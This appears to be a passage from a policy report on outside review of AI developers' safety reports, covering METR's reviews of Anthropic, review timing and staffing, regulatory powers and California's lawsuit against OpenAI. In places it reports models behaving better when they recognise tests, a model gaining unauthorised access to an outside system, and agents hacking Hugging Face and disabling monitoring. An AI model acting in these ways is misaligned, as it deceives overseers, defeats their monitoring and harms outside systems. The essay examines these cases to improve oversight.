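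METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But the company questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could hardly make the result more worrying. If some of the other eleven had misunderstood the question and been too sceptical, nobody would have found out.

METR also doubted that employees can judge how AI affects their own work. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Anthropic's staff may be better judges than most, but METR was especially sceptical of estimates from people who had not spent much time with the new model.

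Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low for now because the model could not fully automate research. METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate research before it replaced researchers, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose only the overall direction. Of the five major claims METR assessed, it was uncertain only about Anthropic's inference. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. It thought this assumption was probably right, but that a model could in principle become dangerous in biology first.

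METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests indicated that the model was not capable enough, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence.

This verdict seems fair, though the outside evidence has weaknesses too. Months of public use could reassure a reviewer in May, but the company didn't have that evidence in February, when the model was new. Public use also provides little evidence about METR's worry about acceleration, since outsiders would hardly notice if the model was speeding up research inside Anthropic.

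METR recommended that the survey use a larger sample, more neutral wording, and an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 per cent. Respondents could also write in a percentage. METR said Anthropic should describe how long respondents had used the model and what kind of access they had. It also suggested tracking measures that might reveal acceleration earlier, such as spending on AI research and improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.

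This review has two versions. METR wrote the second assuming that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer and describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey question did. The second version drops those two objections but still finds the argument inadequate, so the argument would have been inadequate even without the miscounted answer.

### Compliance and sound reasoning

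Checking whether a company has followed its own framework is different from checking whether its reasoning is sound. A company could obey every rule in a weak framework and still take serious risks, or publish a sound report a week late. Compliance is fairly simple to check when the rule is a deadline, but much harder when it is a threshold that takes judgement to apply, because the reviewer has to assess much of the same evidence as someone reviewing the reasoning.

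A reviewer can agree with a developer that risk is low and still doubt its claim that its models have not crossed a threshold, as METR did in its November 2026 review of Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached its threshold for automated research. A doubling in the speed of AI progress can trigger that threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

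These findings are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development by the time it reaches this threshold. If Anthropic notices too late that it has crossed the threshold, those protections may not be in place until the risk is no longer low.

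METR's verdict drew on its larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around fifteen key staff. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own index, which combines each model's scores on many tests. Mowshowitz quotes their estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

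METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff told METR that the AI mostly assisted researchers and did little entirely on its own. That supports METR's objection from May, because research had apparently accelerated without full automation. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

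A doubling is well within the confidence interval, so we can't tell from the index whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The estimate is also for October, three months after the date the risk report covered, and it mostly reflects well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended research. "Plausible" therefore seems a reasonable description. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in her own reading of the study and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

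METR's main objection to the August report was about fair presentation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from fully checking that conclusion.

Even METR was unsure how to interpret some of what it saw. Its view of what might limit further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its final assessment. This is a reason to be cautious about reviews based on less information.

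### Five reviews of one company

METR's October 2026 review was much lighter than the one in November. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They affirmed that the risk was low but questioned the methodology, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Their agreement supports Anthropic's rating less strongly than agreement based on interviews and further data would have.

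| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | Verdict | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed | The models might pursue bad aims without ever writing them down in their reasoning |
| March 2026 | The risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |
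| May 2026 | The risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models is very low | Agreed, but the report did not establish it | The staff survey provides little evidence about the level of risk |
| October 2026 | The risk from misaligned models is low | Agreed | The methodology is questionable |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low, and the models have not reached the threshold | Agreed about the risk, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold | The public report understates how much research has accelerated |

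METR has agreed with Anthropic's risk rating every time, so the disagreements are mostly about how well the company supported it. The ratings may be accurate, but in both March and May, METR relied partly on the public having used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. Reviewers will not have this evidence for models that a company does not release. The August report already covers a model, known as Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release.

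A recurring objection is that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model can tell that it is being tested. METR raised this in October 2025, when it suggested that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its written reasoning. It was also METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March 2026. In August, Anthropic said one limitation of its argument was that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because a model could recognise those too.

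### What outsiders can score without access

Outsiders can also grade companies from what they publish. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Companies generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or say at what level of capability they would pause development.

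The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, covers more than frameworks in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, including governance, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's.

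Scorecards have advantages over a review like METR's. They apply the same criteria to every company, including those that would never invite a reviewer, and no company can block their publication. They can also reveal that a whole industry has neglected something, which a reviewer working on a single report could easily miss.

But they mostly assess what companies write. A company can raise its score by adopting a better policy and then ignore the policy. A company that takes careful precautions but doesn't describe them will score badly, although this gives it a reason to publish more.

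METR's May review shows some of what a reader of public documents would have missed. Such a reader could have noticed that the survey had only sixteen participants, that Anthropic had gone back to five of them, and that Anthropic's argument neglected acceleration short of full automation. But METR learned about the missing answer, the survey's title and the wording of the key question from Anthropic. Without those details, a careful outsider could have called the argument weak but could not have shown that the survey could not support a rating of "very low".

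The same is true of the pace of research. Rodriguez notes that the Anthropic test scores METR analysed included scores from three internal models better than any the public had seen. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's recent models, including these internal ones, raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Reviewers publishing a scorecard that month could have given Anthropic full marks for having a threshold without being able to tell how close the company was to it.

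### Signs of a weak review

Readers can often judge a review without seeing the evidence behind it. These are the main warning signs:

- It gives a single overall verdict, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer found the argument convincing or merely thought the conclusion was probably true.
- It does not list what the reviewer read, whom they interviewed and which requests the company refused.
- All of its evidence comes from the company's own report. The reviewer may have had no choice, but should then describe the review as a limited one, as Jurkovic and colleagues do.
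- It counts objections without grading them. Nine small complaints about wording may matter less than one unsupported assumption at the centre of the argument.
- It treats compliance with the company's framework as proof of safety and never asks whether the framework's thresholds are in the right place.
- It takes comfort from a lack of incidents without asking who would have noticed one. METR advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents for this reason.
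- It makes recommendations that nobody could check, such as "continue to strengthen monitoring".

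## Keeping up with new models

While outside reviewers read a safety report, ask questions and settle redactions, the developer can finish training a better model. METR's 2026 reviews came out five to sixteen weeks after the dates they referred to.

### How late the reviews were

| Subject of the review | Counting from | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Release on 5 February 2026 | 12 March | 35 days |
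| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Release on 5 February | 8 May | 92 days |
| AI agents used inside four developers | End of the assessment period on 16 March | 19 May | 64 days |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's models as of July | Report's cut-off date of 15 July | 20 October | 97 days |
| Automated research by Anthropic's models as of July | Report's cut-off date of 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |

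The last two delays are, if anything, too short, because some of those models were in use before 15 July.

The research institute Epoch AI (2026) found that the median model to lead its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, kept the lead for about seven weeks. Only the first review in the table appeared within that time. A delay of 113 days would matter much less for a state that reports on torture every four years, because it is only about 8 per cent of that interval and the prisons will probably not have changed much.

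AI developers do change in that time. When METR published its May review, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that the review did not apply to it. Between the cut-off date in July and METR's last review in November, Anthropic finished training two more internal models, known as Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

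Part of the delay comes from the developer. Anthropic published its August report 30 days after the cut-off date, and METR's November review followed 83 days later. According to thezvi, a 30-day gap "would have seemed fine" a year earlier. Anthropic's checks of METR's drafts took up some of the 83 days. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

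METR can work faster when it does not have to wait for a report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's study of how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating used company data from 12 August to 29 October. METR published it a week later, on 5 November. That day it released one document about models nearly four months old and another, this study, about progress in the previous month. The study took a lot of preparation, however. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said the company and METR had started the process earlier in the year because they expected progress to keep accelerating.

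### What a late review is still good for

A late review can improve the company's next report, and sometimes the current one. Anthropic sent METR a revised version of its sabotage report on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both the original and the revised version, and expected the public version to reflect the revision.

Late reviews also build a record of the company's judgement. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached its threshold for automated research, and in November METR found it plausible that they had. One such disagreement proves little. But if later evidence repeatedly showed that a company had been too slow to recognise when its models reached a threshold, readers would have good reason to distrust its next assurance before anyone had reviewed it.

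Some evidence also takes months to appear. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company missed this incident in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only after assembling more transcripts for METR in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other case as serious. METR had published both of its reviews of Opus 4.6 before anyone knew about the January incident.

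A review published after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it. When METR published its first review of Opus 4.6, the public had been using the model for five weeks. A company can still add safeguards or withdraw the model at that point, but it cannot undo past misuse, and customers who have built products on the model will object to losing it.

Earlier reviews would have a different weakness. METR drew some of its confidence about Opus 4.6 from public use without major incidents. A reviewer working before release would lack that evidence and have to rely more on tests, which models can recognise. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce reported that models also adapt to who seems to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people they took for employees of AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko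 (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that older models sometimes revealed this recognition in their written reasoning and that newer ones no longer do.

The January incident is also a reason not to put too much weight on a few quiet weeks. It shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months, although it happened in a test rather than in public use and so does not directly contradict METR's observation. A reviewer who has to give an opinion before release should probably accept more uncertainty and ask for stronger safeguards in return, then revise the opinion as evidence from public use comes in.

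### Fixed dates and triggers

Anthropic's promise of a risk report every three to six months gives reviewers a timetable. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also favours regular assessments, at least for misalignment. It calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. METR had tried this in the spring, when it assessed the agents in use at four developers during the same month.

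The drawback is that a model can narrowly miss the cut-off date. If Anthropic finished a model the day after one cut-off and published its next report on a six-month cycle, with the same delays as in 2026, a review of that model would appear almost ten months later. On a three-month cycle, it would still take nearly seven months. A company that knew the date could also wait until the day after to start using a model that might attract criticism.

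A review could instead start whenever a developer has a new model or an incident. Reviewing every small update would waste effort, so there would need to be a minimum trigger, such as a certain improvement on tests or the start of a new large training run. The developer and the reviewer would have to agree on the tests in advance. Otherwise, the developer could avoid a review by choosing tests on which the new model had barely improved.

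Incidents are good triggers for reviews because they reveal where safeguards have failed. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, listed with its other reviews in *Featured Research*, began with an incident rather than a scheduled report. But an incident can trigger a review only once someone notices it, so a review of the January break-in could not have started before August. Companies would also need to report near misses, and reviewers would need staff who could drop their other work at short notice.

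### Approving a method for several models

A reviewer could also assess the developer's method once and apply the conclusion to later models that meet certain conditions. Anthropic tried something similar in its 2025 pilot report. According to METR, the company argued that its assessment of sabotage risk also applied to future models within a specified scope.

This could save a lot of work. For example, a reviewer might accept an argument that covers any model that scores below a certain level on tests of sabotage and runs under the same monitoring. When the developer trained a new model, someone would only have to check those two conditions, which might take days instead of months.

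The method is least reliable when a model is unlike its predecessors. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its misalignment argument that abilities and behaviour may change suddenly as models grow larger. The method also depends on tests that can still distinguish one model from the next. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If a test can no longer show whether a model is within the approved scope, the approval should lapse.

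### Reviewers who stay

METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic could in principle notice a new model while it is still in training. They would already know the company's systems and who to ask, so they would not have to negotiate access again for each review. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to auditors as none, and that what auditors need most is access to people.

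Chiodo also warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its staff for drinks on Fridays may find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, professor emerita of law, innovation and society at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the reviewers every year or so would reduce this risk, though each new reviewer would need time to learn the systems. Having a colleague outside the company read the draft would also help, but METR's six evaluators cannot share confidential evidence with the rest of their organisation.

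Having reviewers present does not make their findings public any sooner. They could publish a short note soon after each important new model, listing what they had and had not checked, and leave the full argument for a quarterly report.

### Holding back a release

Only holding a model's release until the review is finished guarantees that the review comes first. Anthropic would have released Opus 4.6 five weeks late if it had waited for METR's first review, and thirteen weeks late if it had waited for the second. Thirteen weeks is almost twice as long as a leading model typically stays ahead, so a company that waited while its rivals did not could be overtaken before customers had used its model. Customers would also wait longer for improvements, including any to safety.

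The hold on release could be shorter if reviewers started during training, but they would then be assessing a model that was still changing. They would also be under heavy pressure to finish, because every extra day would cost the developer money. A deadline would limit that cost, but a developer could then answer questions slowly until the deadline passed and it was free to release the model. Time the reviewer spends waiting for information should therefore not count toward the deadline.

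These drawbacks seem too great for every minor update but much easier to justify for a model that might cross one of the developer's own danger thresholds. A hold that applied to all leading developers would also be less of a competitive handicap. It would probably require legislation, such as a law giving regulators the power to block releases, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in November.

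### Models that nobody releases

A hold on public release does not affect a model that the developer uses only internally. It could even encourage a developer to keep a powerful model to itself for longer. A model can be dangerous before it is released, for instance if it sabotages the company's safety research or greatly accelerates the development of its successors.

Anthropic trained Models 2, 3 and 4 between the summer and October 2026. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, The Indian Express reports. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, partly because one person's productivity differs from the speed of the whole company. Even a much smaller effect would be a good reason to review such models early.

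Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, but Models 3 and 4 came too late to be included. METR saw test scores for unreleased models in its acceleration study, but that study was about the pace of research, not whether the new models were safe to use.

For internal models, the review could start when a model finishes training or when employees begin to use it for real work. Starting at first use is probably better for most risks, because an unused model can do little harm. But staff may start using a model informally within hours, so the developer would have to tell the reviewer before giving anyone access. Anthropic's August report describes the review the company does before deploying a model internally, and an outside reviewer could join that process without creating a second one.

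### How many reviewers it would take

METR's acceleration study is a useful basis for estimating the labor a review requires because it combined deep access with current data. It took about eleven weeks. If a similar study needs six full-time people, the number METR has embedded at Anthropic, it would take about 66 person-weeks.

A quarter has thirteen weeks, so a team of six could complete one study per quarter, with two weeks left for holidays, redactions and publication. Covering five developers every quarter would take five teams, or 30 people. METR's website names at least 27 technical staff, so METR could not do this alone even if it stopped all its other work.

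The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If each study took three people, 15 would be enough. But the study covered only one subject, while Anthropic's February risk report rated four kinds of catastrophic risk. Separate teams covering all four in the same depth would need 120 people, although they could save time by sharing data and interviews. The eleven weeks also exclude the months of preparation, and the estimate includes no spare staff for incidents.

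A lighter review takes far less staff time. Two people working for four weeks would spend eight person-weeks on each review, or 40 per quarter for five developers, which four people could manage. But they would mostly be checking the developer's written argument, and would probably miss much of what METR learned from internal data.

Funding reviewers may be easier than recruiting them. Assuming each reviewer costs $400,000 a year, 30 would cost $12 million, compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised within six months. But Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. People with those skills could presumably earn more working for a developer. Large studies also take up the company's time. Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of working closely with two Anthropic researchers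 who, it believed, knew the most at the company about measuring the acceleration.

Combining deep and light reviews would be more practical. Two reviewers could stay at each of the five developers to follow new models and incidents, while two shared teams of six carried out the deep reviews. This would take 22 people, and each developer would get a deep review about every seven and a half months. The plan would fail if developers insisted that anyone who had seen their secrets wait before reviewing a competitor, because the shared teams could then not move from one developer to the next.

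## What happens after criticism

When METR objects to something in a safety report, the employees who wrote the report are the first people who can do anything about it. The criticism goes further only if someone decides to take it to senior officers and then a board or trust, or to regulators, courts or legislatures outside the company. These outside bodies have more power but usually take longer to act.

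### The people who wrote the report

Authors can often fix a fault by editing the document, and they usually hear about the fault before the public does. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic and METR each revised their text several times. In 2026, Anthropic also revised its sabotage report and its section on automated research. The second of these revisions settled METR's objections to how the evidence was presented, but not its objections to the quality of the evidence.

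The faults that Anthropic corrected were easy to fix. It could correct its account of the missing survey answer with one sentence, but would have needed a new survey to get better evidence.

When a developer revises a report after a review, the review can look mistaken because readers no longer find the fault in the text. METR (2026) avoided this by directing readers to its review of the original version rather than the updated one. It also promised a further review if changes in Anthropic's public revision affected METR's opinions.

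Authors who disagree with an objection can ignore it. No law sets a deadline for answering a reviewer, and the only consequence of not answering is that the objection appears in the published review without a reply.

A developer can also agree with a criticism without fully addressing it. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its August risk report. According to The Next Web, the review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but suggested that it had lacked the time to address some of them in more detail. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but publishing its objections was more open than leaving them out.

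### Senior officers, the board and the trust

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied to METR's November findings on the day they came out. According to ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought they were the right decision. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including of its compliance with the policy.

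Part of the answer came five days later in Anthropic's prospectus for investors. Zinner compared three versions of one of its paragraphs. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said that it had met its threshold for automated research.

That declaration relied partly on future models, but Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It wrote that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors received the conclusion before the promised analysis was public.

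METR's review may have had little to do with this change. Anthropic had already warned on 2 November, three days before METR published, that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. But METR had been working inside the company for months and could have influenced its thinking earlier. Anthropic also does not concede METR's point about the July models in the filing. METR calculated from the private version of the August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

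Anthropic had planned to have closer monitoring and stronger security in place by this point, but in the filing it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy also sets out stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following on its own.

A reviewer who is unhappy with the officers' answer can appeal to Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but cannot compel either to respond. The trust can request another external review. The blogger thezvi notes that the trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes points at which senior officers, the board and the trust can veto major advances in capability, but adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

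OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California in 2025 that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. If OpenAI stopped holding these reviews, it would have to answer to the Attorney General.

### How often companies respond in public

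Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for responses across the whole industry in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading AI models, which the researchers narrowed down:

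- 211 findings were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of these also met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

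Under this strict definition, a developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, counts as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent. Some of the findings were also only a few months old when the study came out. The 86 per cent is therefore not the share of risks that companies ignored.

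The figure is still worrying because customers and regulators cannot tell an unannounced fix from no fix. Meta at least promised to answer its Oversight Board's recommendations publicly, so outsiders can see when it declines one. An AI developer could easily make the same promise to its reviewers.

Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures for getting a response, fixing the fault and checking the fix.

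Companies may also respond to scorecards. In July 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published its second rating of companies' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in the first rating, nine months earlier, but Meta scored higher in the second, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). DeepMind replied that the rating did not take all of its safety work into account. But Meta had promised governments a framework by February 2025, so it might have improved its score without pressure from SaferAI.

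### What regulators can demand

Companies can ignore a reviewer's criticism but may have to answer a regulator. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and release a safety report with each new model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims.

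| | Who reads the report | Who may criticise it publicly | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public. The state's emergency services office also receives summaries of the risks from internal use | Anyone, but only the published parts | $1 million per violation, if the Attorney General sues and wins |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public and a new office in the state's financial regulator | Anyone, and the office will publish annual reports | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
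| European Union rules on general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office. The public may get only a summary | Anyone, but often without seeing the full report | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator who works with the company | It depends on the evaluator's agreement with the company | None |

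Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Developers it covers will then no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting reviewers. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate only the auditors.

Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. The Attorney General can therefore act if a reviewer discovers that a company skipped a promised test, but usually not if the reviewer only thinks that the company drew the wrong conclusion from its tests. METR's objection that a staff survey could not support a "very low" rating would probably not have been grounds for legal action. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

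A company can weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics can object to the change, but the Attorney General can then enforce only the weaker promises, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

These laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious one, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, and New York will give them 72 hours. Neither state requires a company to answer an external review by a set date.

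The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, including by ignoring its requests for information. It can also evaluate models itself and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. For a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

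The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the law. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most advanced models. The office's staff may therefore know enough to criticise a developer in detail, but they have to keep its secrets, and outsiders, who can criticise freely, may have little to read. The law also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Commission to a serious risk. The panel could become something like a treaty committee, although the Commission decides what to do about its alerts.

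The White House Accord of September 2026 has no such mechanism. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company that broke these promises would mainly risk embarrassment, but it might also face a lawsuit for misleading the public if it had cited them to reassure customers.

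### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which Bonta's office calls "entirely foreseeable".

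IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives more detail about the complaint. The state makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI allegedly made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents access other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** The state argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs its social value.

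Both claims rest on general laws rather than rules written for AI. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments.

The state also asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the fines.

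OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

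Pusateri's reply shows how a company can defend itself by citing external reviews, even critical ones, as evidence that it takes a problem seriously. But the state can use a company's openness against it. OpenAI supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Other developers may decide to write down less. The duty to report serious incidents limits this temptation, because failing to report can also break the law. Legislators could also set much lower penalties for problems that a company reports promptly than for those it hides.

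The state acted fairly quickly. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, served a subpoena in October and sued about four months after the attack. But a judgment could take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved many times.

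A defendant cannot ignore a court the way it can ignore a reviewer. In California, it normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the lawsuit, and if it misses that deadline, the court can decide the case without it.

### Where a political stage could meet

Courts act after something has gone wrong, and they can only decide cases that someone brings. In a political stage, elected or government representatives could question a developer about an expert review before any harm occurs. Legislatures, meetings of governments and forums of companies could each host this stage.

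A legislative committee has the most useful powers. It can often compel an executive to testify in public, and the legislature can change the law if the answers are poor. But legislators do not have to hold a hearing or read a review beforehand, and they may prefer questions that will attract television coverage.

They may also want the companies to prosper. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The conflict of interest is not decisive, since California still sued OpenAI, but it will put pressure on legislators who have to balance the budget.

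Governments could jointly question developers, as they question one another in the Universal Periodic Review. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for evaluating severe risks. A nonprofit, The Midas Project (2025), checked what they had done by the deadline the following February. It found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and it gave six an F. No company did better than a B minus. A public session a year after the summit, with each company's chief executive present, might have made the companies more likely to keep their promises.

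A meeting of governments would also have the biases of the periodic review. The American government would probably defend American developers, and governments hoping for a new data centre would have a reason to soften their criticism.

Companies already have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which is a good place to agree on technical methods but a poor one for holding a member to account. Its members understand the technology better than any legislator, and they can discuss a dangerous flaw without revealing it to attackers. But they are also competitors, and any of them could be the next to face criticism. The forum describes outside assessments as a complement to companies' internal ones, "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

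A legislative hearing seems the best of the three if a law fixes its date and requires it to start from an external review. The company could have 60 days to answer each significant objection in writing, and the committee would then question its executives about the most important disagreements, choosing the questions itself. If the company sent no answer, the hearing would go ahead with the reviewer as the main witness.

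### What experts should decide and what they should leave to politicians

As at the ILO, the committee should not be able to change the experts' findings. If a reviewer concludes that a company's tests cannot rule out sabotage, voting to change that finding will not improve the tests. The company would also lobby legislators who could edit the finding.

The company could still comment on the draft and publish a reply, and the committee could ask a second reviewer for an opinion. These steps would all leave the original finding in place, so readers could compare it with the reply and the second opinion.

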